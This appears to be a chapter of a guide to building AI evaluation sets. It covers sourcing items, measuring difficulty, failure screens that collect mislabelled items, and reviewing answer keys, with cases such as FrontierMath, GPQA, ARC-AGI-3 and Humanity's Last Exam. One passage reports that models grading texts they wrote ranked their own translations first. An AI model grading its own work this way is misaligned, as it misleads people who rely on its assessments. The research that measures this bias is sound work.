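4. It runs the whole proof again through Lean's core checker.

This makes a wrongly accepted proof very unlikely, but the Lean statement may not express what Erdős meant. Fifty of the statements came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain because Epoch's staff are not Lean experts, and says that Epoch is looking for more reviewers.

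A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 papers. In the first run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. A third solution by Astra did not count because it cost $405.

Two solutions against none is too small a difference to establish a ranking. A model with a true success rate of 4% would still solve none of the 68 problems about one time in 16. When Epoch AI gave Astra extra attempts, it solved one of its two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, so luck does not explain those solutions. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved three more. Those five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the scored run. The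 3% score therefore describes Astra's performance at $300 per problem. The other models did not get the extra attempts.

Scores near zero also hide progress, because a model earns nothing for a partial result or for a correct argument that it cannot express in Lean. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

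Unsolved problems also get solved over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the set's web page, reports that people or models had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI handles this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. None of the models it had tested by then had training data from after June, so all 68 problems still counted. If a future model's training data included all 17 solutions, 51 problems would remain, and Astra's score from the first run would fall to zero because both of the problems it solved would be left out.

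Other sets don't require formal proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page of open problems lists questions whose answer is an object that a program can check, such as a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a grid of plus and minus ones with special properties). Most open problems have no such answer. Adamczewski and Bloom add that Epoch AI estimates 10% to 40% of the problems in that set are unsolvable, and that it removed two in July 2026 because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, and experts grade the proofs.

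### Items from templates and language models

A template fixes the structure of an item and lets a program fill in the details. For the city's deposit item, the program could vary the date, the deposit and the deductions, and compute each key from the same legal rule. Changing the numbers makes a memorised answer useless. Extra items take almost no work to produce, but they add little information because they are so alike. Suppose the city made 100 variants of each of ten templates, with a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same template. The 1,000 items would give about as much information as 20 independent ones, according to the formula for related items. A mistake in one template would also produce 100 wrong keys.

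Language models can write more varied items, but more of those items are faulty. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of 2024, write new questions for DROP and CondaQA. The instructions for human writers gave poor results, so the researchers developed new prompts, had the model write eight questions for each passage, and filtered them with further model calls. One of the researchers then judged about 89% of the DROP questions and 73% of the CondaQA questions valid. To remove ambiguous questions, the team paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers, three per question.

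Newer models seem to write better items. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models write 16,669 items in computing, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Automatic checks, which included a model acting as a judge, rejected 3.5% of the items by GPT-5 mini, the best of the six, and 14.1% of those by Qwen3-Next, the worst. These rates may be too low, since the judge can share the misconceptions of the model that wrote the item. Skill at answering questions correlated only moderately (0.37) with skill at writing them.

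A full human check can find what such filters miss. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 synthetic transcripts of AI agents using tools, each labelled safe or unsafe. The unsafe ones are also labelled by source of risk, type of failure and resulting harm. After automatic filtering, five reviewers checked the whole set. They changed only 5 safe-or-unsafe labels, but made 165 corrections to the detailed labels, in 129 of the 497 unsafe transcripts. About a quarter of the unsafe transcripts had therefore passed the filters with at least one wrong detailed label.

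Valid items can still be too easy. Gill and colleagues tested five models on the human-written and the generated questions. On DROP, all five did better on the generated ones; o3-mini's score rose from 74 to 91. On CondaQA the ranking also changed, with GPT-4o going from the lowest accuracy on the human-written questions to the highest on the generated ones. Yet the researchers who compared the two kinds of item had often preferred the generated ones because they followed the guidelines more closely, so asking experts whether an item looks good evidently does not show whether it is hard.

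Experiments with students give mixed results. In *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, 30 unedited questions by Claude were easier than 30 by dentistry teachers and separated strong from weak students less well. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* found no significant difference in either respect after experts had reviewed the model's questions, but with only 24 questions on each side it could have missed a moderate one. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), students scored lower on the AI-written questions (74% against 83%). *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies up to November 2024 and rated the certainty of the comparisons as very low. The Vietnamese exams suggest that a question's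 difficulty for students may be a poor guide to its difficulty for models. The results of Gill and colleagues are more relevant to evaluation sets, although the models they used are now old.

A set may also favour the model that wrote it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages with little training material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. Each model ranked its own translations first. The researchers measured the bias as how many places higher a model ranked itself than the other two ranked it on average. When they replaced the grading model with an independent quality measure, Claude's bias fell from 0.55 of a place to 0.09, so most of it came from the grading. GPT-4.1's fell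 only from 0.29 to 0.24, which suggests that the texts it wrote favoured it.

This is probably because models write within a narrow range in these languages. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, and models translated their own garbled texts better than rival models did. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias, though not equally for all models. Zheng and colleagues found mostly modest advantages for models from the same family as the model that wrote the items. Their setup left less room for bias, since they graded 78% of the answers against objective keys and used a separate model to grade the rest. *Silencer* (2025) even reports that some models tend to score lower than they should on sets written by models.

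A builder who needs generated items should therefore use several models to write them, prefer answer keys that a program can check, and have each remaining item graded by a different model from the one that wrote it. In *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT graded a problem it had written itself with perfect consistency, but this doesn't show that the grades were correct, because it could have made the same mistake every time.

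### The seven sources compared

| Source | Example | Answer keys | Exposure to training data | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned experts | GDPval: 1,320 tasks | Good after outside review | Low until publication | Few authors with similar ideas |
| Examinations and competitions | 18 Vietnamese exams | Official and well tested | High | Difficulty meant for people |
| Public records of work | SWE-bench Verified: 500 tasks | Taken from real outcomes, of uneven quality | High | Tests that reject working solutions |
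| User logs | WildBench: 1,024 tasks | None; experts must write them | Depends on who holds the logs | Too much of what users already ask |
| Unsolved problems | FrontierMath Erdős: 68 conjectures, about $20,000 per model tested | None; a program checks proofs | None until someone publishes a solution | Scores near zero |
| Templates and models | ATBench: 1,000 transcripts | Exact for a sound template, uneven for models | Low at first | Easy or repetitive items; favouritism |
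| Translated or revised sets | MGSM: 250 problems in ten languages | Inherited, with their errors | About as high as for the original | Concerns of the original authors |

### Mixing sources in a set of 300 items

A workable rule is to fill each stratum from the source closest to the target population and add another source only to close a gap the builder can name. Each item keeps a source label so the builder can compare scores across sources.

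For the city, the closest source is its archive. Suppose that 40% of the letters concern deposits, 30% repairs, 20% rent increases and 10% evictions. With 300 items, the plan might look like this:

| Stratum | Archive letters | Written by lawyers | From templates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Repairs | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Rent increases | 15 | 45 | 0 | 60 |
| Evictions | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
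| Total | 225 | 55 | 20 | 300 |

The lawyers write most of the letters on rent increases because the law changed in January and few letters about the new rules have arrived. They also write ten eviction letters to replace real ones that would identify the tenant even without a name. The templates cover combinations of dates and deductions that the archive lacks, and each template produces no more than two items. If 40% of tenants give permission, the city has to ask roughly 560 tenants to obtain its 225 letters.

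The set excludes law exam questions because tenants don't write the way examiners do. A model could draft some of the 55 new letters, but a lawyer would have to check every one, and the city should not use a model it intends to test.

Comparing scores by source label can reveal only large problems in a set this size. A gap of up to about 24 points between a model's scores on the 100 archive letters and the 20 template items on deposits could be due to chance. If a model scores 90% on the template items and 60% on the archive letters, the templates are probably too easy, and the city should replace them with 20 more real letters.

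## Making items difficult for the right reason

The city now has its 300 items and tries them on four current models. If each model solves more than 90% of them, the scores are too close together to help the city choose. Before the city throws out the items that every model solves and collects more like the others, it has to find out why the others are hard. Models may fail an item because the letter calls for careful legal reasoning, or because the lawyer who wrote the answer key miscounted the days.

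### Four meanings of "difficult"

Builders use the word for at least four properties, which need different measurements.

| Meaning | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Current models fail | Run them on the item | A wrong key has the same effect |
| Experts need a long time | Time them at work | The work may be tedious for people and trivial for a computer |
| Skilled non-experts fail even with web search | Give them time and a browser | Models may have absorbed the specialist literature |
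| Few systems of a given strength succeed | Compare many systems on many items | The result depends on which systems took part |

An item can be difficult in one of these senses and easy in another. Adding up 400 rent payments takes a caseworker an hour but takes a program almost no time. A builder should choose the sense that fits the decision. The research organisation METR, for example, rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs, because it wants to know how much work a system can take over. The city mainly needs items that distinguish between the models it might buy, which is the last sense in the table.

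### Difficulty and discrimination of an item

Educational testers have a standard way to describe that last meaning. Item response theory places items and test-takers on one scale. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a system of ability s solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A system whose ability equals b has an even chance, and the larger a is, the more steeply the chance rises around that point. Three invented items from the city's set show how this works for four systems, with zero as average ability:

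| Item | b | a | s = −1 | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit with three deductions | 0 | 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Vaguely worded letter | 0 | 0.3 | 43% | 50% | 57% | 65% |
| Two overlapping rules on rent | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% |

The deposit item and the vague letter are equally difficult by this definition, but only the deposit item separates weak systems from strong ones. Success on the vague letter depends largely on guessing what the tenant meant.

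The theory also defines an item's information, a²P(1 − P), which measures how much the item contributes to an estimate of a system's ability. For the average system, the deposit item provides as much information as 44 vague letters. It provides little for the strongest system, which almost always gets it right. For that system, the item on overlapping rules provides about 14 times as much. A set therefore needs good items whose difficulty is near the ability of the systems it compares.

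Estimating a and b requires fitting the formula to the results of many systems on many items, and the city's four models are far too few. Classical test theory uses two simpler statistics, the share of systems that solve an item and the correlation between success on that item and the score on all the others. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another paper on the OpenEval archive, calculates both for 567 items from MMLU, using 66 models from before November 2023, and for 1,000 items from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using 72 models from after June 2024. On one MMLU item the correlation was 0.84, and success rose steadily with the models' scores on the rest of the test. On two others, models with higher scores on the rest of the test did worse.

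MMLU-Pro had far fewer items with low or negative correlations, which suggests that its builders improved the questions. But many of its items had become very easy for the newer models. Some also separated strong from weak models poorly even though experts had reviewed them, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recommend checking these for ambiguity, wrong answer keys and unintended clues. A low correlation is a reason to reread an item, but it doesn't prove a fault, because an item that tests a different skill from the rest of the set can also have one.

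These statistics can't show whether the hardest items are sound. If no system solves an item, its scores don't vary and no correlation can be calculated. Sound and faulty items then give the same result, so someone who knows the subject has to check them.

### GPQA: experts succeed, other skilled people fail

The builders of GPQA used people to check both whether an item was hard and whether its key was right. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the procedure, experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions. Other experts, who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field, then answered them and got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, even though they spent over 30 minutes per question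 on average and had unrestricted use of the web.

The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. Requiring both experts to succeed also filters out most questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose each expert independently picks the right option 65% of the time and each wrong option about 12% of the time. Both experts would match a correct key on 42% of questions, but a wrong key on only 1.4%. If 5% of the draft questions had wrong keys, only about 0.2% of the questions that passed would have them. The filter is weaker in practice because experts with similar training share misconceptions and tend to choose the same wrong option.

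A question enters Diamond only if both validators answered it correctly, so their score on the subset is 100% by construction and cannot serve as a human baseline.

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the set appeared. In May 2026 *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still called Diamond a meaningful way to tell leading systems apart, but by September Artificial Analysis had dropped it from its index as saturated. The questions were hard to answer with a search engine, but that did not keep them hard for models. The procedure is still worth copying because it produces good answer keys, and especially because its test of difficulty does not depend on any model failing.

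### ARC-AGI-3: people succeed, models fail

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that are easier for people than for machines. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells with at most seven kinds of action, and the player has to work out both the goal and the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the set, explains how the developers tried to make the games hard without making them obscure. The games use only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. The first level is easy and teaches the basic interaction. Later levels are harder because the player has to combine what the earlier ones taught. The developers rejected games that only repeated one idea on a larger scale.

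The developers also tested for two kinds of false difficulty. A program played at random for up to a million steps to find any non-introductory levels that luck alone could solve. Ten members of the public then tried each game, which qualified only if at least two of them completed every level at first sight. If fewer did, the developers watched recordings to see where people got stuck, which often pointed to an unclear rule or an unintended jump in difficulty, and then revised the game.

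The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on this threshold. It means that some people solved each game, but a typical person may well fail several. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The scoring rule makes the set even harder. For each completed level, it divides a human baseline by the number of actions the system took and squares the result. A system that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level, although the official runs would stop it earlier, at five times the human median. A system can therefore score near zero because it used too many actions to solve levels, as well as because it solved none.

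When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the minimal software interface that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* recommends for comparing providers like for like. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure and describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated.

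The gap between the two figures shows that some of the difficulty lay outside the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made this argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the argument. On the Standard harness, Astra's score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. On the other harness, it never fell below 96.7%. By September, the remaining difficulty for Astra evidently lay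 mainly in deciding what to write down between moves.

Whether that is the right kind of difficulty depends on what claim the score is meant to support. ARC Prize holds that a generally intelligent system should manage its own notes through a plain interface, and only a shared interface allows a fair comparison between providers. A company that will use Astra inside OpenAI's products learns more from the other score. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled, which is a good solution for any evaluation set whose scores depend this much on the software around the model.

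### What a failure screen collects

Most builders cannot run a game studio or pay experts to spend half an hour on each question. Screening out the items that models solve costs little more than running the models. Humanity's Last Exam and several well-known image sets used this method. Builders usually assume that an item must be hard if many models fail it.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a preprint from Meta, Guo (2026) tested this assumption on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. People have relabelled all of them twice, so a researcher can apply any screen and count the wrong labels among the images that remain. Guo used 103 image classifiers, including 66 trained on ImageNet's own labels, which were used for the main screens. Guo counted a label as wrong if annotators for the newer relabelling, ReImageNet, did not find the named object in the picture.

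| Screen | Images that survive | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 11.1% |
| One common classifier (ResNet-50) fails | about a quarter | 28% |
| At least 40 of the 66 fail | 7,303 | 38% |
| At least 50 of the 66 fail | 5,735 | 42% |
| All 66 fail | 1,892 | 61% |

The older relabelling puts the share in the last row even higher, at 69%. Many of the other survivors are also doubtful, because their label is right but the picture shows several labelled objects. Only 11% of the survivors are what a builder wants, namely correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was there.

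A simple formula connects the quantities:

θ = πc / f

π is the share of wrong labels before screening, f the share of all images that survive, c the share of mislabelled images that survive, and θ the share of wrong labels among the survivors. Among N images, πN have wrong labels and πcN of those survive. Dividing by the total number of survivors, fN, gives θ.

For the strictest screen, π is 11.1%, f is 3.8% and θ is 61%. Solving for c gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 = 0.21, so about 21% of the mislabelled images survive. The other 39% of the survivors are correctly labelled. Correctly labelled images make up 88.9% of the set, so their survival rate is 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%. A mislabelled image is therefore roughly 12 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one. For the looser screen of 50 classifiers, the same calculation gives survival rates of about 43% and 7.5%, a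 ratio of less than 6.

Even the strictest screen thus removes most of the mislabelled images. The classifiers reproduce many wrong labels, presumably because they learned from training labels with similar errors. But the screen removes a far larger share of the correctly labelled images, so most of the remaining images are mislabelled.

Across Guo's ImageNet screens, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images left halved. A curve fitted to the 66 classifiers predicted the results of screens built from two other families of models, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. It was less accurate on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of new photographs made by the same method. There it predicted 46% wrong labels under the strictest screen, but people who relabelled the images found 67%. A builder can expect a strict screen to raise the share of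 wrong labels, but has to measure the size of the increase on a sample of the new material.

Selecting images that a model got wrong did not measurably raise the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A. Its builders collected images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and annotators then kept those that clearly showed a single object. Guo had one person check 200 of the released images without seeing any model's output. That person found 60 too unclear to decide and judged 10% of the other labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The true figure is uncertain because so many images were undecided. When Guo applied only the automatic step to ImageNet images from the same 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24%. This suggests that the annotators removed many wrong labels from ImageNet-A, although the two sets of images come from different sources and can't be compared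 directly.

Wrong labels affect models' scores more than their ranking. ImageNet-Hard is a set of images that one model, CLIP, misclassified however the builders cropped them. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo rescored the images that do contain an ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that ReImageNet lists for each image. The best model's accuracy rose by one percentage point, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. Rankings may change more after very strict screens. Under the 66-classifier screen, some models moved by up to 13 places when Guo kept only images whose labels both relabellings confirmed. However, only 41 images remained, so much of that movement could be chance.

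### Evidence from text

All this comes from one preprint about images, and language models answering written questions might behave differently. Guo has a companion study of text answer keys in preparation. The closest published measurement on text comes from Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021). In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they studied a form of adversarial filtering, which uses a model to find and remove easy items. They used four English-language sets and 18 models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the text, removed the items that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few more dropped out.

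On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%; guessing gives about 33%. Five people had labelled each validation item in MNLI and in SNLI, a similar set. The stronger the filtering model, the more often those people had disagreed about the remaining items.

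This is consistent with Guo's result but is not an equivalent measurement. An item on which people disagree may be mislabelled, ambiguous or easy for a careless person to get wrong, and Phang and colleagues could not tell these cases apart. Guo found a similar pattern in questions about images, where people had disputed 19% of the official answers overall but 66% of the answers to questions that six models all failed. OpenAI found faulty tests among often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which suggests a similar effect in programming. It is reasonable to expect the effect in text, but nobody has yet published a curve like Guo's for language models.

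### The bias against the models in the screen

A failure screen also treats the tested models unequally. Suppose that models A, B and C do equally well on a draft of 1,000 items, each solving 800, and the builder keeps only the 200 that A fails. A now scores zero. If B comes from another company and shares 120 of those failures, it scores 40%. If C is closely related to A and shares 160, it scores 20%.

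Phang and colleagues observed this effect when they filtered a set with one model and then tested a separately trained copy of it. The copy usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. They found signs of the same bias in ANLI, for which people wrote items to fool a particular model. In the last two rounds, the target model scored markedly below chance. CLIP ViT-L/14, the model used to screen ImageNet-Hard, ranks last of Guo's 103 models on that set. Correcting the labels moves it up only a few places, so label errors explain little of its low rank.

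A company could benefit from this bias, intentionally or not, by screening a new set with a rival's models and then using the set to compare those models with its own. Builders should therefore publish the names of the models they used for screening, and readers should check them before trusting a ranking.

Language models add another distortion because their answers to the same question can vary between runs. If a model solves an item nine times out of ten, one failed run is enough to put the item into the set, even though the model will probably solve it the next time. Running each model several times before deciding whether to keep an item reduces this effect.

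### Raising difficulty without collecting faults

Screening is safer when people check the surviving items. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Models not used in the screening scored 22% on the 5,735 images, 44% on the 444 and 79% on the whole validation set. The confirmed images were still hard, but only about one in 13 of the screened images was kept. Most sets will lose fewer, because Guo also excluded correctly labelled pictures with several objects.

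The check also has to cover some items that the models solved. The strictest screen discarded 79% of ImageNet's mislabelled images, so a builder who reviewed only the remaining images would miss most of the errors in the original collection. If all four models fail 24 of the city's 300 items, the lawyers should examine those 24 and also a random sample of the other 276, which lets them estimate how many of the easier items have wrong keys.

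Screening with several model families spreads the bias, as Phang and colleagues suggest, though they point out that it costs more and still collects disputed items. Requiring every model to fail makes the screen stricter and so raises the share of faulty items, as the step from 50 to 66 classifiers did in Guo's experiment. It is usually better to keep items that most of the families fail, or to draw equal numbers from each family's failures. The builder should then measure the set's difficulty with models that were not used to select it.

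Writing harder items avoids the screen. Asking about an obscure statute that applied to houseboats for two years would make the deposit item in the city's set harder, but a model that happened to have read the statute would succeed, and one with better legal judgement might fail. Adding steps is closer to the advice office's work. For example, the tenant could have left a week late, already received part of the deposit, and disputed one deduction but accepted another. ARC-AGI-3's later levels use the same principle.

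Adding steps to an item can turn a small error rate into a low score without requiring deeper reasoning. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten independent steps in 60% of cases and twenty in 36%. Separate points for intermediate results show where a model went wrong. Errors also accumulate for the person who writes the answer key. A lawyer who makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred will produce a wrong key for nearly a tenth of the ten-step items, so these need more careful review than short ones. Items should also be no longer than those that occur in the target population. If tenants' letters rarely raise more than three issues, a set full of letters with ten is a poor test of how a model would handle the office's daily work.

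A set needs some easier items too, to avoid the uninformative scores near zero that most models got on FrontierMath Erdős. Easier items also help detect faults in the testing software. If a model that normally handles simple deposit questions fails most of them, the software may have cut off the end of the lease.

The best plan for the city is probably to leave its 300 items unchanged, since they were chosen to represent the letters it receives, and to add a separately scored group of hard ones. With 60 hard items, a score of 50% would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the group could reveal a large difference between two models but not a small one.

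## Reviewing questions and answer keys

So far, only the lawyers who wrote the answer keys for the city's items have checked whether they are right. Other reviewers can find errors in the keys, but how many they find depends on what they see before they answer.

### The steps of a review

1. Check that the question is well posed. It must contain what a solver needs, allow one answer or a definable range of answers, and ask for something the scoring rule can mark.
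2. Have an expert solve it blind. The expert gets the prompt and the materials, but not the key, the author's reasoning or any model's response.
3. Compare the expert's answer with the key, using the same rules for equivalent answers as in the real test.
4. Adjudicate any difference. A further expert sees both answers and the reasoning behind them, without knowing which is the key.
5. Repair the item with the smallest change that makes it correct, and record the change.
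6. Have somebody new solve the repaired item blind, because a repair can introduce another error.
7. If the experts still disagree, mark the item as uncertain, note why, and leave it out of the score.

For example, in a letter from the city's archive, a tenant asks whether she may hold back rent because her heating has failed. The answer key is "no". A lawyer who answers without seeing the key writes that it depends on when the tenant reported the fault, which the letter doesn't mention, and the adjudicator agrees. The lawyers therefore change the key so that a reply earns the point if it explains the rule and asks for the date. Adding the date to the letter would be the smallest fix for an exam question, but tenants often leave out such details, so the change would make the letter less like the ones the office receives.

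Blind solving is the slowest step. At 20 minutes per item, two blind solves of 300 items take 200 hours. Reviewers who read a plausible argument first are likely to follow it, including its mistakes, so they may miss errors if they are shown the key and asked whether it looks right, although this would be much quicker.

### How many errors two reviewers leave

Suppose that 10% of the keys are wrong and each reviewer misses 40% of the wrong ones. After one review, 4% of the items still have a wrong key. The effect of a second review depends on whether the second reviewer overlooks the same errors:

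remaining errors = share of wrong keys × share the first reviewer misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the remaining error rate is 10% × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6%. If both miss the same errors, it is 10% × 0.4 × 1 = 4%, and the second review removes no further errors. Real reviewers fall in between, since experts with similar training share some misconceptions. Two reviewers who have read the author's reasoning will share more.

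Reviewers also make mistakes on items with sound keys. Among the city's 300 items, 30 would have wrong keys and 270 sound ones. If each reviewer also gets 10% of the sound items wrong, and one disagreement is enough to send an item to the adjudicator, she receives about 76 items. About 25 of them have wrong keys. The other 51 or so have sound keys, which she would make wrong if she always sided with the reviewer who disagreed. The share of false alarms can be much higher on harder material. The experts who validated GPQA got only 65% of its questions right.

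The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many wrong keys both have missed. Suppose each finds 18 wrong keys, and 11 of these appear on both lists. Together they have found 25. If they work independently, the estimated total is 18 × 18 / 11, or about 29, so about four remain. The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If both find the same 18, the formula gives a total of 18, with none remaining, even if there are 12 more. A safer test is to plant some wrong keys and count how many the reviewers catch, but this works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

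### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI compiled Humanity's Last Exam from questions by experts in many fields. Contributors could submit a question only after showing that leading models failed it. This screen raises the share of wrong answer keys. In the first round of review, reviewers rated whether each question suited its field and was complex enough. In the second, they selected the best of the questions with good reviews. Their instructions required precise questions with a single, objectively correct answer, but reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers ran a programme for the public to report errors.

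In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its software on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed strange answers. It had experts and its own tools compare the answer keys with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers conflicted with the literature. FutureHouse gave a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

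One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail, which encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers.

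The exam's team responded with its own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. The team argued that other sets at this level have similar rates, and that physicians often disagree about complex cases. It reported that the rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule it considered close to FutureHouse's method.

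The different rules for flagging a question therefore explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the questions, because if qualified experts disagree about an answer, the question lacks the single correct answer that the exam's instructions required. A model can then lose the point for agreeing with one expert instead of another. Such a question could still be useful if the key accepted both positions.

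Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions, judging each question, its final answer and its author's reasoning separately. Outside experts assessed each part, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts weighed the results. A question passed unchanged only if there was positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound.

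Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and models suggested more. A final expert then chose or combined the proposals, making as few edits as possible. In one chemistry question, the molecular masses could not add up to the stated total, so the reviewers corrected the masses without changing the task. In a medical question about complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye, they changed the site of the damage from the reticular formation to the midbrain, where that nerve originates.

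| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 | 26.7% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

More than 27% of the original keys were right, because in some of the repaired questions only the author's reasoning was faulty, which doesn't affect a model's score. The uncertain group partly reflects the limits of the reviewers' expertise. Repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and questions from fields where answers are harder to verify mostly went into the uncertain group. Each uncertain question is labeled with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could settle it.

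The scores give a better idea of how many questions had errors that mattered. Zhai and colleagues report average gains of 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected text-only questions, and their detailed results for seven models range from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the questions whose wording or answer they had changed, the gains were 30 to 40 points. If the rest of the set stayed the same, dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that were changed. For GPT-5.2, that is 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, and the result is nearly the same for most of the other models. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a fault in the wording or the key, which is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology.

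None of the seven models overtook another, but the gaps narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

The repaired questions were also easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 solved 52% of them, compared with 43% of the whole corrected set. The original failure screen probably explains some of this, because models would have appeared to fail an easy question if its key was wrong. Models also helped write the repairs, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, though Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gain of 8.2 points was not unusually large.

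### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. Its review looked more thorough than that of Humanity's Last Exam. When Epoch AI announced the set in November 2024, it reported that expert mathematicians had checked every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, which Epoch AI compared to the error rate of ImageNet. Epoch AI planned more expert reviews and larger rewards for people who reported errors.

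The first version eventually had 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. At the estimated rate, about 18 of them would have been faulty. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Mathematicians then checked them. The result was version 2, whose changes appear in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026):

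| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems make up 42% of the original set, more than eight times the early estimate. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the other tiers, possibly because very hard problems are harder to repair.

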